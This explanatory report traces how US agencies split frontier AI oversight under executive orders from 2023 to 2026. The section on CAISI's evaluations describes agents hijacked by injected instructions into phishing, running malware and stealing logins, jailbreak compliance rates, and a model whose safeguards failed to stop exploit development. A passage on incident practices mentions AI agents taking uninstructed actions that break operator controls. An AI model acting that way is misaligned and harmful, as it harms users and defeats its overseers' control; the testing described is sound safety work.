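# How US agencies divide the oversight of frontier AI, and what happens when executive orders reassign the work

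## The agencies and how an executive order gives them work

Several US agencies share the oversight of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some help repair software flaws that a model could exploit, and a few can penalise developers. Presidents have divided much of this work by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies on how to use powers and money they already have. Joe Biden signed one in October 2023. Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025 and has since issued orders of his own.

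On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning that their hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The NSA is the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency inside the Defense Department, which recent orders call the Department of War. But CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, had been testing frontier models since 2024. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The order does not mention CAISI, and it names the centre's parent agency, NIST, only once, in a list of offices to consult. It also did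 not close CAISI or cancel its agreements with developers, so both bodies kept a claim to the work.

### The agencies

The Commerce centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress founded in 1901 as a measurement laboratory. NIST can run tests and publish voluntary standards, but it cannot order an AI company to do anything. Commerce set up the centre in 2023 by departmental decision rather than by statute. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the abbreviation in most documents of the period). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

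CAISI's main asset is its standing with industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in government and the lead in unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. Anthropic and OpenAI first made agreements with it in 2024, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the three companies in that title followed in May 2026. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. The centre also works with firms that build tests, such as the data company Scale AI, whose 600-question chemistry test is the subject of FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The centre gets only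 $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The NSA is far larger and works mostly in secret. Harry Truman created it by memorandum in 1952, and Congress has since passed statutes on its staff and its surveillance powers. It can test models using staff with security clearances, classified networks and its knowledge of how foreign governments break into computers. But it has no regulatory power over AI developers, and the June order makes their cooperation voluntary. Its deputy director nevertheless had large ambitions for the programme, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

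The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), established by a 2018 statute, is the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks. It can issue binding operational directives, which apply to federal civilian agencies but not to private companies. It also has working relationships with state governments, hospitals and utilities. Under a 2022 statute, it writes the rules on which cyber incidents critical infrastructure operators must report.

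Treasury, which dates from 1789, seems an odd member of the group. It administers financial sanctions and helps oversee the security of banks, with which it has long-standing ties. The June order put it in charge of a clearinghouse for repairing software flaws across the whole economy, which is well outside its usual work.

The Energy Department, created by a 1977 statute, owns the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. It therefore has scientists who may lawfully handle nuclear secrets, and some of the world's largest computers. The June order leaves the department out, but three days later, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, Trump gave it a part, alongside the NSA, in securing data centres and advanced AI technologies.

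The June order also omits two agencies with legal power over companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department like NIST, runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States, and can fine companies that proceed without one. The Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices under a 1914 statute and can compel companies to hand over documents. It does not test models itself, but it could, for example, pursue a developer that misled customers about its safety testing.

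The two White House offices have few staff and no power to penalise anyone, but they advise the president directly. Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 and the post of National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, in 2021. The OSTP director is now also the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the title that appears in the orders. It is hard for an outsider to know which official to ask. When Senator Ted Budd wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the NSA, he wrote to the heads of both White House offices and copied the letter to five more officials: the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the NSA director. The letter is dated 26 June, less than four weeks after the order (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

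### What an order can and cannot do

The Constitution does not define executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a legal survey for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has the force of law only when the president uses a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. In the classic example of a failed order, President Truman told the secretary of commerce in 1952 to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could stop them. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither the Constitution nor a statute authorised it and Congress had earlier considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

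Judges still use the scale that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against the will of Congress. Most provisions in AI orders are fairly safe on this scale, since a president needs little extra authority to tell a department how to use its own staff. A duty on private developers would be less safe. The June order cites only the Constitution and the laws in general as its authority, and it expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing of AI models.

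Even an order about vocabulary cannot change the statutes. By October 2026 Trump had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is the source of CAISI's latest name. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the instruction covers official communications and non-statutory documents.

Money is the harder limit, because only Congress can appropriate it, and an order that moves a task from one agency to another does not move the funding. Congress can also refuse to fund an order it dislikes. Franklin Roosevelt provided for a Legal Examining Unit in the civil service in a 1943 order, and appropriations acts still barred any spending on it in 2009. By contrast, after an executive order moved the functions of the old Shipping Board to the Commerce Department, Congress gave Commerce money for the salaries of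 staff to carry them out, in acts that mentioned the order. The Supreme Court took this in 1937 as Congress's approval of the transfer. That precedent is a useful comparison for the AI orders, which tend to reassign work without Congress funding the new agency to do it.

An order also lasts only as long as a president wants it to. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can make an order durable by writing its terms into a statute, or cancel one that rests on power it delegated, but it rarely intervenes. Richards cites a study in which Congress had modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. This makes hiring awkward for an agency, because a specialist may take a year to recruit and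 clear, and the next president may end the task.

The closing section of the June order states most of these limits in much the same language that ends nearly every order. Readers tend to skip it, but three of its clauses are important to the division of work.

The first preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". So NIST kept its statutory authority to test and measure, whatever the NSA gained in June. Two agencies can lawfully evaluate the same model, and the order gives neither a legal ground to stop the other.

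The second makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency without money for a task can miss its deadline without violating the order. This could happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that Treasury had not specifically requested money for its clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The only cost the order assigns is that of its own publication, which the Department of War is to pay.

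Under the third clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's label for its model cannot sue under the order, and neither can a rural hospital that never receives the help the order mentions. Courts can still review what an agency does to carry out an order and set aside actions that conflict with a statute. But a suit over a task that an agency never performed would need a basis in some law other than the order.

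### The drafting verbs

The White House budget office usually sends a draft order to the agencies it would affect, under a procedure John F. Kennedy set out in 1962. The agencies argue over the exact wording, commonly through three or more drafts, and the president seldom takes part at this stage. Some important orders have skipped this procedure. When agencies do follow it, they often bargain over the small connecting phrases. The June order doesn't define these phrases, so the explanations below use their ordinary meanings.

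"Shall" is a command. The agency that is the subject of the verb is the lead agency and has to do the task, and the president can hold its head to account if nothing happens. How much the command requires depends on the verb after "shall". Treasury "shall form" a clearinghouse within 30 days, and anyone can check after the deadline whether it exists. The secretary of war "shall prioritize" the defence of his department's networks, which he could claim to be doing already.

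In an executive order, the phrase "through the Director of" specifies which part of a department does the work. Statutes often give powers to a cabinet secretary, so the order addresses "the Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Director of" CISA. The secretary remains accountable, and CISA's staff do the work. The phrase also excludes other parts of the department. Commerce takes part in the June order through the director of NIST, so its advice comes from the standards agency and not from the export-control bureau.

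"In consultation with" requires the lead agency to ask the listed offices for their views before it acts, but the agency does not have to follow those views. When the NSA director makes the determination about covered models, he must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. NIST has a right to be consulted on the design of the testing process but, on the face of the text, has no such right on the determination.

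"In coordination with" calls for more than consultation, though how much more is open to argument. The budget office must look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection "in coordination with" the National Cyber Director and CISA. This is usually understood to mean that the agencies should keep their work from conflicting and take serious disagreements to the White House. A Commerce regulation on a different subject, *15 C.F.R. § 13.5*, offers some support for this reading. It says the secretary "consults with and seeks advice from" other departments to "assure full coordination", which treats consultation as a way to achieve coordination. But one regulation is weak evidence of how a president's lawyers use the words. Adding "as appropriate", as the section on frontier models does, weakens the requirement because the lead agencies can then choose whom to coordinate with.

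These conventions work well enough when a sentence has one subject. In the section on frontier models, a single "shall" applies to Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and the sentence doesn't put any of them in charge. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the order, which lists the lead agency first for each task, puts the NSA first for the classified tests and Treasury first for the voluntary agreements with developers. That is a sensible guess at how the agencies would divide the work, but the order itself doesn't make this division.

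The phrase "such a determination" causes more trouble because it is unclear what it refers to. The order directs the three agencies to build the tests, determine the threshold and share assessments with developers, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Senator Budd's office took this to mean that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share the assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director both sets the standard and decides whether each model meets it. The second reading fits the text better because the order uses "determine" for the threshold, but the order should be clear enough that careful readers agree on who holds the power.

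### Overlap, duplication and orphaned tasks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has standard terms for cases where several agencies work in one field. Since 2010, a statute has required GAO to look for such cases every year, and it explains its method in *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015).

Fragmentation, in GAO's usage, means that more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need and that the service could be improved. Nine agencies in one field are not fragmented if rearranging them would improve nothing. Overlap means that agencies have similar goals, engage in similar activities or serve similar people. Duplication, which is narrower, means that two or more agencies do the same things or provide the same services to the same people. GAO treats the three as points on a continuum, with fragmentation and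 overlap as possible early signs of duplication. It accepts that a large or complex problem may justify having several agencies work on it. The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi likewise distinguish redundancy from shared regulatory space in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012).

Frontier-model testing meets the definition of overlap. CAISI's remit includes cybersecurity evaluations, and the June order directs the NSA, CISA and Treasury to build tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". The overlap becomes duplication only if two agencies run much the same tests on the same model for the same developer. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 already blurred the obvious division, in which CAISI does unclassified testing and the NSA does classified testing, because they provide for testing in classified environments and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Outsiders cannot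 easily tell how far the tests now coincide, partly because one of the two sets is classified. GAO had complained in 2015 that reliable data on the cost and performance of federal programmes were scarce.

These GAO terms describe having too many agencies on a task, and none describes having too few. An orphaned task is work that no agency is assigned to do, or that the assigned agency lacks the staff, money or power to carry out. The second kind is harder to spot because an agency is officially responsible for the work. Treasury's clearinghouse would be an example if the department could find neither the money nor the engineers for it. The same policy can contain both overlap and orphaned tasks, as when an order adds a third agency to a popular job and assigns nobody to a dull one.

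The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that gives agencies nonbinding advice on procedure, recommended in 2012 that agencies with overlapping responsibilities use interagency agreements, joint rules and consultation requirements. It also recommended that they track whether the coordination helped.

On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. Reports of these incidents still go to three places. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a company sends CISA any cyber incident reports the law requires, and may choose to share AI-specific details with CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre.

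The table shows which body claims which function. It includes the Justice Department because the June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. "Advises" means the lead agency must consult that body.

| Body | Testing | Setting thresholds | Vulnerability repair | Incident reporting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, within NIST | Leads unclassified evaluations | NIST advises on the process | – | Takes voluntary reports | – |
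| NSA | Shares the classified tests | Makes the determination | Advises Treasury | Takes voluntary reports | – |
| CISA | Shares the classified tests | Advises the NSA | Advises Treasury; issues directives to civilian agencies | Takes legally required reports | Federal civilian agencies only |
| Treasury | Shares the classified tests | Shares the process | Leads the clearinghouse | – | Financial sanctions |
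| National Cyber Director | Advises | Advises the NSA | Advises Treasury and CISA | – | – |
| OSTP | Advises | Advises the NSA | – | – | – |
| Energy Department | Works with CAISI on evaluations | – | – | – | – |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | – | Technical limits in export rules | – | – | Export licences and fines |
| Federal Trade Commission | – | – | – | – | Unfair or deceptive practices |
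| Justice Department | – | – | – | – | Criminal prosecution |

The agencies that test the models are almost entirely separate from the agencies that can punish a developer. CAISI and the NSA need the consent of the companies whose models they test. The export-control bureau, the trade commission and the Justice Department can act without that consent, but the June order gives them no role in the testing. If an evaluator finds something alarming in a model and the developer does nothing about it, the evaluator has to persuade another agency to act, and the June order sets out no procedure for that.

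## The 2023 order that put the Commerce Department at the centre, and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department a role in both testing frontier models and compelling their developers to cooperate. It directed NIST, which is part of the department, to write guidance on testing the models, and directed the department itself to make developers report their results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in June 2026 he rescinded the national security memorandum that had filled in many of its details. But CAISI and its first agreements with developers date from the period when the order was in force, and the arguments of 2026 are hard to follow without knowing which of the old assignments lapsed.

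### How the order divided the work

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, especially in hacking and biology. It had to coordinate with the Energy and Homeland Security departments, but Commerce led because the order assigned it the work.

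Within 90 days, the secretary of commerce had to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

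A company can't be sure that a model fits this description until after training and testing. So the order set interim thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in under twelve days.

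Developers had to disclose their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and their red-teaming results. The order imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. Those rules relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

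The Energy Department had 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and, as far as funding allowed, build them. The tools had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy security threats. Homeland Security was responsible for critical infrastructure. The agencies overseeing each sector had to send it a risk assessment every year, and it had to incorporate NIST's voluntary risk framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. The president's national security adviser and the budget office would then coordinate steps to make parts of those guidelines mandatory, which was probably the closest the order came to ordinary regulation.

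The order required Treasury to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, a small task compared with the economy-wide clearinghouse it received in 2026. The order also split the work of using AI to find and fix flaws in government software between Defense, which covered national security systems, and Homeland Security, which covered the rest. That boundary was easy to follow because it depended on who owned the system.

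The order divided the work on biology less cleanly. It directed NIST to develop benchmarks, Energy to build evaluation tools, Homeland Security to report to the president on how AI could help someone make biological weapons, and Defense to commission a study from the National Academies. These tasks differed, so the agencies could overlap without duplicating each other's work. But the order's safety provisions did not direct any of them to test each new frontier model before release.

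### The Institute and the 2024 memorandum

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The order had given NIST most of the tasks that the Institute would work on, but Commerce decided on its own to create an institute, which the order had not asked for.

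NIST was a sensible home for the Institute. It had published its AI risk framework in January 2023, and because it does not regulate AI companies, a developer could show it an unreleased model without giving evidence to an enforcement agency. The Institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in an interview quoted in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that it focused on advanced AI, especially frontier models. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered tests before and after release. But no statute established the Institute, so a later secretary could close or redirect it.

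The president gave the AI Safety Institute firmer standing on 24 October 2024, when he signed National Security Memorandum 25. The 2023 order had called for a memorandum on AI in national security, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum also divided up the testing of commercial models. It made Commerce the government's "primary" point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary, unclassified testing before release, according to the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University. Commerce was to do this through the AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

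The memorandum divided testing partly by subject and partly by classification level. The Institute would run unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, would develop classified tests of whether a model could help in offensive hacking. The Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks and report on them to the president every year, according to the American Institute of Physics.

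This division was clearer than the 2023 order's. Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems also had to share the results with the Institute within 30 days of finishing, as JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* reports. The Institute had 180 days to issue guidance to developers and, according to FedScoop, to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The 180 days ran out on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

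The Institute and the NSA were still both responsible for cyber testing. On 20 November 2024 Commerce announced a group that could coordinate their work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Institute chaired it, and its members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its national laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and run joint red-teaming exercises.

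Commerce said the group's purpose was to prevent adversaries from misusing American AI to undermine national security. The group could also spare developers from answering the same questions for several agencies, and keep each agency from assuming that another was covering a given risk. But chairing the group gave the Institute no authority over the other departments, so the arrangement depended on their willingness to take part.

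### How well agencies carried out the order

GAO selected 13 of the 2023 order's requirements for review and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them as of June 2024. It published the findings that September in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told MeriTalk, "Rarely for GAO, we had no recommendations."

The result has little bearing on frontier models because GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, had clear deliverables and concerned the government's own management of AI and its hiring of AI staff. According to Government Executive (2024), the six bodies responsible were the Executive Office of the President, the budget office, the federal personnel office, OSTP, the General Services Administration and the US Digital Service. None of them is a testing agency. The review excluded NIST's red-teaming guidelines because they were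 not due until July 2024, and the developer reports because they did not concern management or hiring.

The 13 requirements were also a small sample of the order's total, which GAO later put at over 100. The audit is decent evidence that agencies will meet a clear deadline for a document or a plan, but much weaker evidence about continuing work that needs laboratories and staff with security clearances.

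### The revocation, task by task

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked actions. The entry for the AI order is one line long, with no instructions about the tasks already under way.

In the same document, Trump told the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. Three days later he signed an order on AI (Federal Register, 2025), which assigned the review of actions under the Biden AI order to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. Two sets of officials now had to do much the same review of AI actions. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy,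 or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.

Revocation cancelled the president's instructions all at once but left agencies' existing powers in place. Whether a task continued depended on whether an agency could do it under its own authority and wanted to.

| Task | Who had it | What it rested on besides the order | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing guidance and benchmarks | NIST | NIST's own statute | NIST could continue |
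| Voluntary tests of frontier models | AI Safety Institute | Commerce's decision, agreements with developers, the 2024 memorandum | Continued under the Institute's new name, CAISI |
| Compulsory reports from developers | Commerce | Defense Production Act | Instruction ended; no owner |
| Reports on foreign training runs | Commerce | Emergency powers statute | Instruction ended; emergency remained in force |
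| Nuclear testing | Energy | The 2024 memorandum | Assignment stood until June 2026 |
| Classified cyber testing | NSA | The 2024 memorandum | Assignment stood until June 2026 |
| Yearly AI risk assessments for infrastructure | Sector agencies, reporting to Homeland Security | Nothing specific to AI | Duty ended |
| Making infrastructure guidelines mandatory | National security adviser and budget office | Regulators' existing powers | No owner |
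| AI safety board | Homeland Security | Homeland Security Act | Duty ended; power to have a board remained |
| Inventories of the government's own AI | Most federal agencies | Advancing American AI Act | Continued |

The inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI are the easiest case to trace. The CIO Council's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) bases them on a statute, Biden's order and a budget office memorandum. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the same statute, but replaces Biden's order with one from Trump's first term and the memorandum with a newer one. The inventories continued after Biden's order was revoked because Congress had required them and the new administration issued new instructions.

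The infrastructure guidelines had no such support. Regulators of power, water or transport could still adopt AI rules under their own statutes. But the 2023 order had put two White House offices in charge of getting them to do so, and neither of the January 2025 orders reassigned that job.

The cloud rules relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015. When Trump reported the revocation of the 2023 order to Congress in March 2025, he stated that this emergency remained in effect. The emergency powers were therefore still available to Commerce, but the 2023 instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs was no longer in force.

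### The rule on compulsory reports

The developer reports came closest to giving the government regular information about frontier AI without relying on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, handled them. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing frontier models or planning to.

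A single survey soon goes out of date, so BIS proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. A company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a very large cluster, or planning either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS moved biological models, which have a lower threshold, to a separate survey.

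The burden looks light. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all of them together, or about 330 hours each if 15 reported. The lower bound was zero because the rule was meant for the next generation of models, and its computing threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

The Defense Production Act allows surveys of whether American industry can supply the national defence. BIS surveys normally ask about matters such as employment, supply chains and finances. BIS now wanted the results of tests of AI models for risks involving biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, which required a more ambitious legal argument. It argued that the government had to know whether these models were reliable and secure because military equipment would increasingly contain them, and that the defence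 industry had to prepare for adversaries who used them.

The first argument fits the statute fairly well. The second is weaker because it treats a danger to the public as a question about industrial capacity. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide the point.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, a little over three months before the change of president. BIS did not finalise the rule in that time, and a proposed rule is not binding. BIS seems neither to have issued a final version afterwards nor to have formally withdrawn the proposal. In February 2026, a regulatory tracking site still showed no final rule paired with its copy of BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*.

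BIS could still have issued the rule after the revocation by rewriting the passages that relied on Biden's order. Its survey power came from the 1950 statute, through a 2012 order that delegated it to Commerce, and Trump left that order unchanged in January 2025. (The chain of authority may have changed since. Lathrop GPM's *Navigating the Second Trump Administration*, a law firm's list of presidential actions, includes an order of 13 March 2026 that adjusts "certain delegations" under the statute.) But BIS had no instruction to use the power, and the administration did not want the reports. No regular survey followed the mandatory one of January 2024, and CAISI continued to learn about unreleased models through voluntary agreements.

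### The end of the 2024 memorandum

The 2024 memorandum, Memorandum 25, stayed in force for more than 16 months after the order behind it was revoked. In January 2025 Trump only told his national security adviser to review Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced Memorandum 25, along with its "associated guidance", on 5 June 2026. Until then the Institute, under its new name, still had a presidential assignment as industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

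The replacement is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The secretary of commerce is not among the replacement's 15 addressees, and the public text never mentions Commerce, NIST or CAISI.

The NSA gained the most. The defence secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The NSA's AI Security Center, together with Defense, Energy and the intelligence director, also had to form partnerships with willing companies. These could include red-teaming exercises and help against "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs. This gives developers a second way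 to work with the government, for security help and joint tests, besides their existing one through Commerce.

The public text of NSPM-11 has no counterpart to two of the old memorandum's provisions. The first established a single point of contact for developers. CAISI still describes itself that way, but now on Commerce's authority. The second required agencies to send their test results to the Institute within 30 days. NSPM-11 instead requires agencies that form the new partnerships to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies "when practicable". It also promised a classified annex within 90 days, so a rule on sharing results may exist in classified form.

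## The Commerce Department's testing centre since 2025

After Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum in June 2026, CAISI's claim to be industry's main contact in government rested on a departmental statement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it on 3 June 2025, when he announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The centre's official tasks have changed little since then. But in 2026 it lost two directors in about three months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. By November its staff were reportedly answering to a White House office.

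### The tasks Commerce and the White House set

Lutnick presented the change as an end to "censorship and regulations" that earlier officials had justified on national security grounds. But according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, much as the Institute had done. It would stay inside NIST and help write guidelines for securing AI systems. Its evaluators would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

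The larger change concerned foreign models. CAISI now had to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors or other covert behaviour in adversaries' models. It also had to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That is an odd role for a testing laboratory, because a body that argues for American companies abroad will find it harder to be seen as a neutral judge of their products.

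The statement directed CAISI to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, OSTP and the intelligence agencies to develop test methods and run evaluations, but gave it no authority over them. It put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only and named nobody to lead the classified ones, which the 2024 memorandum still covered at the time.

In July 2025 the White House added to the list in America's AI Action Plan, which set out the administration's priorities for the technology. The plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Less than a year later, White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing.

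The centre's agreements with developers covered five companies by May 2026, but they remained voluntary and did not require the companies to fix problems the testers found. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, points out that nobody in the federal government is legally required to take the centre's findings into account.

### Two published evaluations

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including some public ones and others it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Private tests are useful because a developer is less likely to have trained its model on the questions.

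The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.

In one set of security tests, the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks for a user, while the evaluators fed them malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulated environment. In another test, the evaluators made openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique to word them in a way that gets around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8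 percent for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

These results are useful, but some are stronger than others. The jailbreaking figures are easy to interpret because NIST gives both rates. The hijacking figure is a ratio, so readers of the summary can't tell how often the American agents failed. The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones is based on one American model, which matched the performance of DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less. Lutnick's comment on the report, that "American AI dominates", is much broader than anything the evaluators measured.

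In the other evaluation, in July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out offensive hacking, according to a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (Khanna (2026)). This finding concerns whether the model attempts attacks and does not measure how often they succeed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in late July, so the two institutes must have finished their tests within days of the release or had access before it.

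Both evaluations covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so CAISI did not need the developer's consent. The public learns much less about CAISI's work on unreleased American models. Transformer reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, but it may also have reported its findings privately, or the companies may have chosen not to credit it, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the quality of its testing.

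### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, the centre began testing foreign models and signed agreements with three more developers. It also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Spreading the loan over two years, Transformer estimates that the centre has about $15 million for 2026.

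The loan explains why published comparisons with Britain differ. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation and put the US centre's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer included the loan and put the British budget at almost six times the American one. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. CAISI's team is small but well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Hiring more people like him is expensive. If an evaluator cost $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the whole appropriation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

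Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, made a similar point to the House science committee in July 2026. He said CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" because the experts it needs can earn much more at private companies, and he wanted an organisation that could bring them in for "tours of duty". The centre still had $10 million at the time of the hearing. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, told Kratsios the right figure was probably closer to $100 million a year.

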